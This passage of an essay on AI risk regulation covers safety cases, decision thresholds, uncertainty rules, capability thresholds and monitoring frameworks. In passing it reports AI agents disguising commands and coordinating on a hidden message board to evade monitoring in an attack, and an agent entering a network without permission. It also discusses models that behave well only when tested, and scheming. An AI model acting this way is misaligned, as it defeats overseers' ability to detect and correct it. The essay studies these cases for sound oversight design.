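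Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. They mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release and rest on tests that found no serious problem. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the case for its safety. Feakins and colleagues also criticise one AI safety case for supporting a claim about cyberattacks with evidence but no argument for why that evidence was sufficient.

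This criticism seems right about what a good case should contain, but AI developers may not be able to supply it. An engineer can predict the effect of a thicker blade much better than a developer can predict the effect of changing a model's training data. AI developers may therefore have to rely on tests more than safety engineers would like, which makes it more important whether a model could recognise that it is being tested.

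Safety cases are also open to backward reasoning, because the author knows the required conclusion from the start. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that merely confirms an earlier decision. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks from the beginning of development. That would help, but a company under commercial pressure could still collect it selectively. One proposed remedy is to have someone else write a *risk case*, arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

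People also disagree about how much of a safety case should be numerical. Feakins and colleagues accept qualitative arguments, and they expect many of engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for systems as unpredictable as advanced AI. Yet they recommend a British principle under which a developer must reduce risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. To apply that principle, the developer needs at least a rough idea of how much each precaution reduces the risk. They cite one such figure, a claim by OpenAI and Apollo Research that a training method cut scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%.

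Attaching a number to the whole argument is harder. Suppose a case relies on ten claims, all of which must be true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If her doubts are independent, her confidence in the whole case is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%. If the same underlying doubt affects every claim, her confidence could be as high as 95%, and if no two claims could fail together, it would be only 50%. The total therefore depends heavily on how the claims are related, which is what she is least likely to know. A system can also be safe even when the argument for its safety is faulty, so 60% confidence in the case would not mean a 40% chance of disaster.

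Numbers are more useful for individual claims. When an incident occurs, an official can update only the claims it bears on. For example, Anthropic's discovery that it had missed a break-in for three months should lower her confidence in any claim that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. She can ask the developer to repair that part of the case, and the other claims stand unless they also relied on the monitoring.

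## How should a probability lead to a decision, and which tools help?

Suppose the official is deciding whether to suspend a model for a year. Call the probability that the model will otherwise contribute to a disaster in that time *p*, and the loss from the disaster *L*. Suspension costs *C* and prevents a share *e* of the loss. If she waits, the expected loss is *pL*. If she suspends, she pays *C* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Suspending is cheaper on average when

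*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, or *p* > *C*/(*eL*)

If suspension costs $2 billion and prevents 60% of a $100 billion loss, the threshold probability for suspending is 2/(0.6 × 100), or 3.3%. At a probability of 5%, waiting has an expected cost of $5 billion. Suspending has an expected cost of $4 billion: $2 billion for the suspension itself and $2 billion for the losses it would not prevent. The decision-maker should therefore suspend even though she thinks a disaster is very unlikely.

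It is easy to overestimate the share of the loss that suspension would prevent. If most users would switch to a rival's equally capable model, suspension might prevent only 20% of the loss, and the threshold would rise to 10%. The formula also treats a 5% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $5 billion. A government that is especially averse to catastrophes can use a larger figure for the loss.

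### What more evidence is worth

If the official could find out for certain whether the disaster was coming, she would suspend only when it was. That would cost $42 billion in 5% of cases and nothing in the rest, or $2.1 billion on average. Her best choice without the information costs $4 billion, so perfect information would be worth $1.9 billion.

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose one gives a warning for 90% of models that would cause a disaster and 10% of those that would not. A warning would raise her probability to 32%, and she would suspend. A clean result would lower it to 0.6%, and she would wait. The test would reduce her expected cost to about $2.6 billion, so it is worth about $1.4 billion.

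A weaker test might give warnings for 60% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. A warning would raise her probability to 7.3%, but a clean result would lower it only to 3.4%, still above the threshold. She would suspend either way, so the test has no value for this decision.

Testing also takes time. If the risk and the cost of suspension are both spread evenly over the year, suspending the model for a month costs about $170 million and prevents about $250 million in expected losses. At a probability of 5%, she should therefore suspend the model during a month-long test.

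### When experts disagree

Suppose her experts' estimates range from 1% to 8%. At 1%, waiting costs $1 billion and suspending costs $2.4 billion. At 8%, waiting costs $8 billion and suspending costs $5.2 billion. The ordinary average of the two extremes is 4.5%, which is above the threshold, but their geometric mean is 2.8%, which is below it. Whether the model stays in use would therefore depend on a technical choice about how to combine the estimates.

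A better approach is to ask how much credence she would have to give the higher estimate to justify suspension. If one of the two estimates must be right, suspension is worthwhile when she thinks the 8% has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. She may be able to judge whether it does even if she can't say which expert is correct.

She can also look for a cheaper measure. Suppose extra monitoring costs $100 million and prevents 20% of the loss. These are the expected costs in billions of dollars:

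| Probability of disaster | Wait | Monitor | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 4.5% | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 8% | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.2 |

Monitoring is better than waiting whenever the probability exceeds 0.5%, so all her experts' estimates justify at least monitoring. Having monitoring as an option also raises the threshold for suspension from 3.3% to about 4.8%, because suspension now has to be better than monitoring as well as waiting. A regulator that compares each drastic measure only with waiting will use drastic measures too often.

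### Deciding without a single probability

Under *deep uncertainty*, people can't agree on the probabilities or even on which model of the problem to use. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and these rules give different answers here.

A strict precautionary rule ignores probabilities and chooses the option with the least bad worst case. If the disaster happens, the total cost is $100 billion after waiting, about $80 billion with monitoring and $42 billion with suspension, so the rule favours suspension. It would favour suspension even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, which is hard to defend. The rule also gives no clear answer if suspension could cause its own disaster, for example by depriving hospitals of a tool they use to detect intruders.

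Another approach keeps the whole range of probabilities. In an influential version published by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler in 1989, the decision-maker judges each option at its least favourable probability in the range and picks the one with the best expected result. This again favours suspension, whose expected cost never exceeds $5.2 billion. The rule gives the most pessimistic expert great influence, so someone has to decide whose estimates belong in the range. A less demanding version rejects an option only if some other option does better at every probability. This rules out waiting but leaves open the choice between monitoring and suspension.

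A third rule minimises the largest possible *regret*, the extra cost of an option compared with the best one for the true probability. Suspension costs $1.5 billion more than monitoring if the probability is 1%, while monitoring costs $1.3 billion more than suspension if it is 8%. The rule therefore narrowly favours monitoring.

*Robust decision making*, which researchers at RAND developed, tests policies against many combinations of assumptions and looks for one that does tolerably well under most of them. In this example, suspension fails badly if users can easily switch to another model. Even at 8%, it is worse than doing nothing if it prevents less than a quarter of the loss. Monitoring fails if attacks happen too fast for anyone to respond. An official might therefore start with monitoring and specify what evidence would lead her to suspend. I find this the most useful of these approaches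 for AI, because it directs attention to the assumptions that could make a policy fail. But it still requires judgements about probability, because someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include.

### Risk limits and capability thresholds

A regulator could set a limit on the risk itself or on something easier to measure, such as a model's capabilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies use a model's capabilities to define what is too dangerous to release, and do not seem to use limits on risk. They propose that companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Each release would then not depend on an unreliable estimate of risk, and outsiders could examine the justification for the capability threshold.

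For example, suppose a regulator will tolerate $500 million a year in additional expected damage from AI-assisted hacking. A risk model estimates the damage at $100 million if AI scores 40% on a hacking test, $300 million at 60% and $800 million at 80%. A straight line between the last two points puts the capability threshold at 68%, before any safety margin. If later incidents show that the damage at each score is twice the model's estimate, the threshold should fall to 55%. Formal updating would change the threshold, but developers would still only have to run the test.

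Later work suggests that companies have made little progress on the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework a score of 16% for setting a risk tolerance. The framework gets some credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it does not state what probability of such harm would be unacceptable.

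*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are not quantitative enough to enforce consistently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' cyber thresholds, including Microsoft's, which used "meaningful uplift", and Amazon's, which used "material uplift". Magic, a smaller developer, set one of its thresholds at a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. The paper also describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. People could argue indefinitely about whether that uplift was "meaningful", but they could at least try to measure a fall in cost.

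Many organisations instead judge *marginal risk*, the difference in risk from some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers use different baselines, so their results are hard to compare. A moving baseline can also hide a large total increase. If each of five successive models raises the risk by 20% over the previous model, no single release looks alarming, but the risk ends up about 2.5 times as high as it was at the start.

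Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative so that people can tell when a model is approaching them, but they do not propose a definitive one. Touzet and colleagues would have independent experts audit developers' risk models but let policymakers set the limits, because how much risk to tolerate is a question for democratic debate.

### Rules written before the incident

An official can reduce the temptation to reason backwards by writing her rules in advance. The rules should list the propositions she tracks, the usual likelihood ratio for each common type of evidence, and the losses used to set each threshold. They should also include a review date, since a ratio chosen for one generation of models may not suit the next.

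A single threshold can make policy unstable. If she suspends a model above 5% and restores access below 5%, a weak report with a likelihood ratio of 1.05 can move her estimate from 4.9% to 5.1% and reverse the decision. She could instead suspend above 5% and restore access only below 3%. Going from 5.1% to 3% takes evidence about 1.7 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. The gap should be wider when suspending and restoring access are expensive, and narrower when a needless month of suspension does serious harm.

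She also needs to say what evidence will count towards restoring access. A suspended model can't cause incidents among the public, so months without incidents are not evidence of safety. Suppose she suspended a model at 8%, and the developer claims to have fixed the fault. If a faulty model would misbehave in 5% of test runs and a repaired one never would, 21 clean runs would bring her estimate below 3%. But if there is a 40% chance that a faulty model would recognise the tests and behave well in all of them, no number of clean runs could bring her estimate below about 3.4%. She would need another kind of evidence, such as an outside check of the repair.

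Developers will respond to the rules. If every report raises the official's estimate and there is no penalty for silence, honest companies are at a disadvantage. One remedy is to assign a higher likelihood ratio to an incident the regulator discovers itself than to one the developer reports promptly. The higher ratio is also sound reasoning, because concealment is evidence about a company's safeguards.

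Keeping test questions secret may also help, but it isn't a complete solution. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated six AI companies competing for 51 groups of customers, with 13 benchmarks introduced over 40 rounds. The companies learned which skills the benchmarks rewarded and invested in those, even where customers needed something else. Hiding the test items and skill weights from the companies narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

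Dave and colleagues present their simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. It also models companies that want high scores, whereas a developer taking a test of dangerous capabilities may want a low one. A regulator therefore has to guard against developers making little effort to bring out their models' abilities. It could give an outside team a fixed budget to try to raise the score, then base its decision on the higher of the developer's result and the team's.

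### Choosing among the tools

| Tool | What it needs | How well tested it is |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence log with likelihood ratios | A spreadsheet and a few trained staff | The CIA's trials exposed disagreements between analysts but did not show better forecasts of rare events |
| Bayesian network and simulation software | A risk model and many expert estimates | Engineers have used it for decades, but AI risk models are too new to compare with later losses |
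| Forecasting platform | Questions that resolve clearly and a regular group of forecasters | Large tournaments on political events, but a record of underestimating AI progress |
| AI forecaster | Clear questions and up-to-date information | Probably level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, but unproven on rare harms |
| Incident database | Consistent reports, with duplicates removed | Useful for finding cases, but too incomplete to provide rates |

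The log is the obvious tool to start with. It takes little effort to keep, and it makes the other tools work better by recording which evidence an official has already counted.

Programs such as GeNIe and bnlearn carry out the calculations in a Bayesian network reliably, but someone has to supply the probabilities. A yes-or-no variable that depends on four others needs 16 probabilities, and one that depends on eight needs 256. Jackson and colleagues, who use AI-assisted phishing as their example, favour these networks because they can combine test results with other evidence and show the uncertainty. A network can still leave out how people adapt. For example, profitable attacks attract more attackers, and companies spend more on defence as their losses rise. Building a network makes sense for a threat the regulator will assess many times, but probably not for a single unusual incident.

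Governments have found it easier to collect forecasts than to use them. US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020 but never made its forecasts a regular part of their reports. Britain's government set up a forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. A regulator could avoid collecting unused forecasts by asking only questions whose answers could change a pending decision.

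AI forecasters are so cheap that an official can ask them the same question every day. When she is investigating a model, she should not rely on it, or on others from the same developer, to estimate its risk.

### Two frameworks and the incidents they would face

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes automating much of this process with a monitor that continually estimates the risk from a deployed AI system and adjusts the system to keep that risk within a budget. The monitor predicts how the system will behave, measures how surprising the actual behaviour is and infers whether the cause lies in the data, the hardware or the model. It then chooses an intervention and updates its own parameters.

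In their example, an AI assistant tells a clinician that two medicines taken together need no special monitoring. The monitor had assigned only a 4% probability to such a confident answer without sources, so it flags the exchange. It infers a 97.7% probability that the risk from the assistant's data sources is elevated. The rule is to do nothing up to 30%, disable a doubtful source between 30% and 90%, and above 90% also require two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. The monitor predicts that this last intervention will reduce the probability to about 2%.

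This shows clearly how a posterior can trigger graduated action, but Banerjee and Raju chose all the numbers, including the size of the improvement. A flag alone would be weak evidence. If 4% of ordinary answers were of this type, an assistant answering 10,000 such questions a day would produce 400 flags.

Banerjee and Raju prove 28 theorems, including some on how quickly the monitor would detect and contain a problem. Each theorem depends on assumptions, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that these hold for arbitrary real systems or tested CENTRY experimentally on large ones. They assume that the monitor sees everything the AI system receives and does, that its risk estimates are well calibrated where a guarantee requires it, and that an effective intervention is available.

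These assumptions would have fitted the Hugging Face attack poorly. OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands, and they were using an improvised message board weeks before the attack. A monitor that learned normal behaviour from that period might have treated the messages as normal. CENTRY's three main sources of risk also exclude human oversight and the deployment environment, although weak containment was central to the attack. CENTRY seems better suited to a narrow product with a stable pattern of use, such as the clinical assistant, than to agents that may try to evade monitoring.

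The other framework is simpler. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah calculate

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average loss from the harm

Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations concentrate on preventing failures and neglect the second factor, which depends on how quickly people can notice a failure and stop it. They also assume that the level of automation does not affect the chance of a failure, and that a failure always causes harm once the system acts on it. Neither assumption is reliable. They accept that the first may not hold, and the second did not hold in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where a maintainer rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted.

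The only real incident they work through is the failure of Knight Capital's trading software, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They treat the actual loss as the expected loss, assume a 90% chance that a failure causes harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, and conclude that each software deployment had about a 98% chance of failing. This is a mistake, because one disastrous deployment does not show that nearly all deployments fail.

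The error matters for deciding how much to spend. Srivastava and Sah estimate that better human oversight would cut the chance of harm after a failure from 90% to 15%. With their 98% failure rate, this saves about $370 million per deployment. With a failure rate of one in 1,000, it saves $375,000 per deployment. The proportional reduction is 83% in both cases. This is the more useful result because it is an estimate of *e*, the share of the loss that a measure prevents.

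Knight Capital's software was also not the kind of AI system that regulators now worry about. Srivastava and Sah leave a proper test to future work, and suggest that it use more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, along with the corresponding number of deployments. They also note that most incident databases don't record how automated a system was. Regulators could add this to their reporting forms now.

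### From report to recorded decision

A small regulator could run the following procedure with three staff, a spreadsheet and someone with the authority to decide. Before any incident, it would set the costs and thresholds for each action. In this example, it requires extra monitoring when the probability is above 0.5%, suspends access at 5% and restores it below 3%.

1. *Log the report.* A member of staff records what happened and when, who reported it and how it came to light, and checks whether it duplicates or shares a cause with an earlier report. Suppose a developer reports that an agent in a public product entered a supplier's network without permission and did no damage.
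2. *Find the current estimate.* The proposition is that this model will contribute to a disaster within a year if access continues. The last recorded estimate is 2%, so the model is already under extra monitoring.
3. *Judge the evidence separately.* Two people who have not seen that estimate each write down how much more likely such a report is if the proposition is true, with a reason. One chooses a ratio of 2 and the other a ratio of 4.
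4. *Calculate with both ratios.* A third person works out posteriors of 3.9% and 7.5%. She doesn't average them, because the threshold for suspension lies in between.
5. *Look for evidence that could settle the matter.* The product's logs should show whether the agent chose to enter the network or a person directed it. Before seeing them, the two assessors agree on a ratio of 3 if the agent acted on its own and 0.3 if a person directed it. The developer has three days to provide the logs.
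6. *Compare the results with the thresholds.* If the agent acted on its own, the estimates rise to 11% and 20%, and both call for suspension. If a person directed it, they fall to 1.2% and 2.4%, and monitoring continues. The staff would then open a separate entry for deliberate misuse. If the logs don't arrive, the decision-maker has to choose with the estimates still on either side of the threshold, and she treats the missing logs as evidence too.
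7. *Decide and give reasons.* The decision-maker may depart from the result, for instance because hospitals rely on the model, but she must explain why in writing.
8. *Record the decision.* The entry includes both sets of estimates, any dissent, the evidence that would reverse the decision and a review date. Staff also add a forecast that they can score within months, such as the probability that the developer will report another unauthorised intrusion by the end of the quarter.
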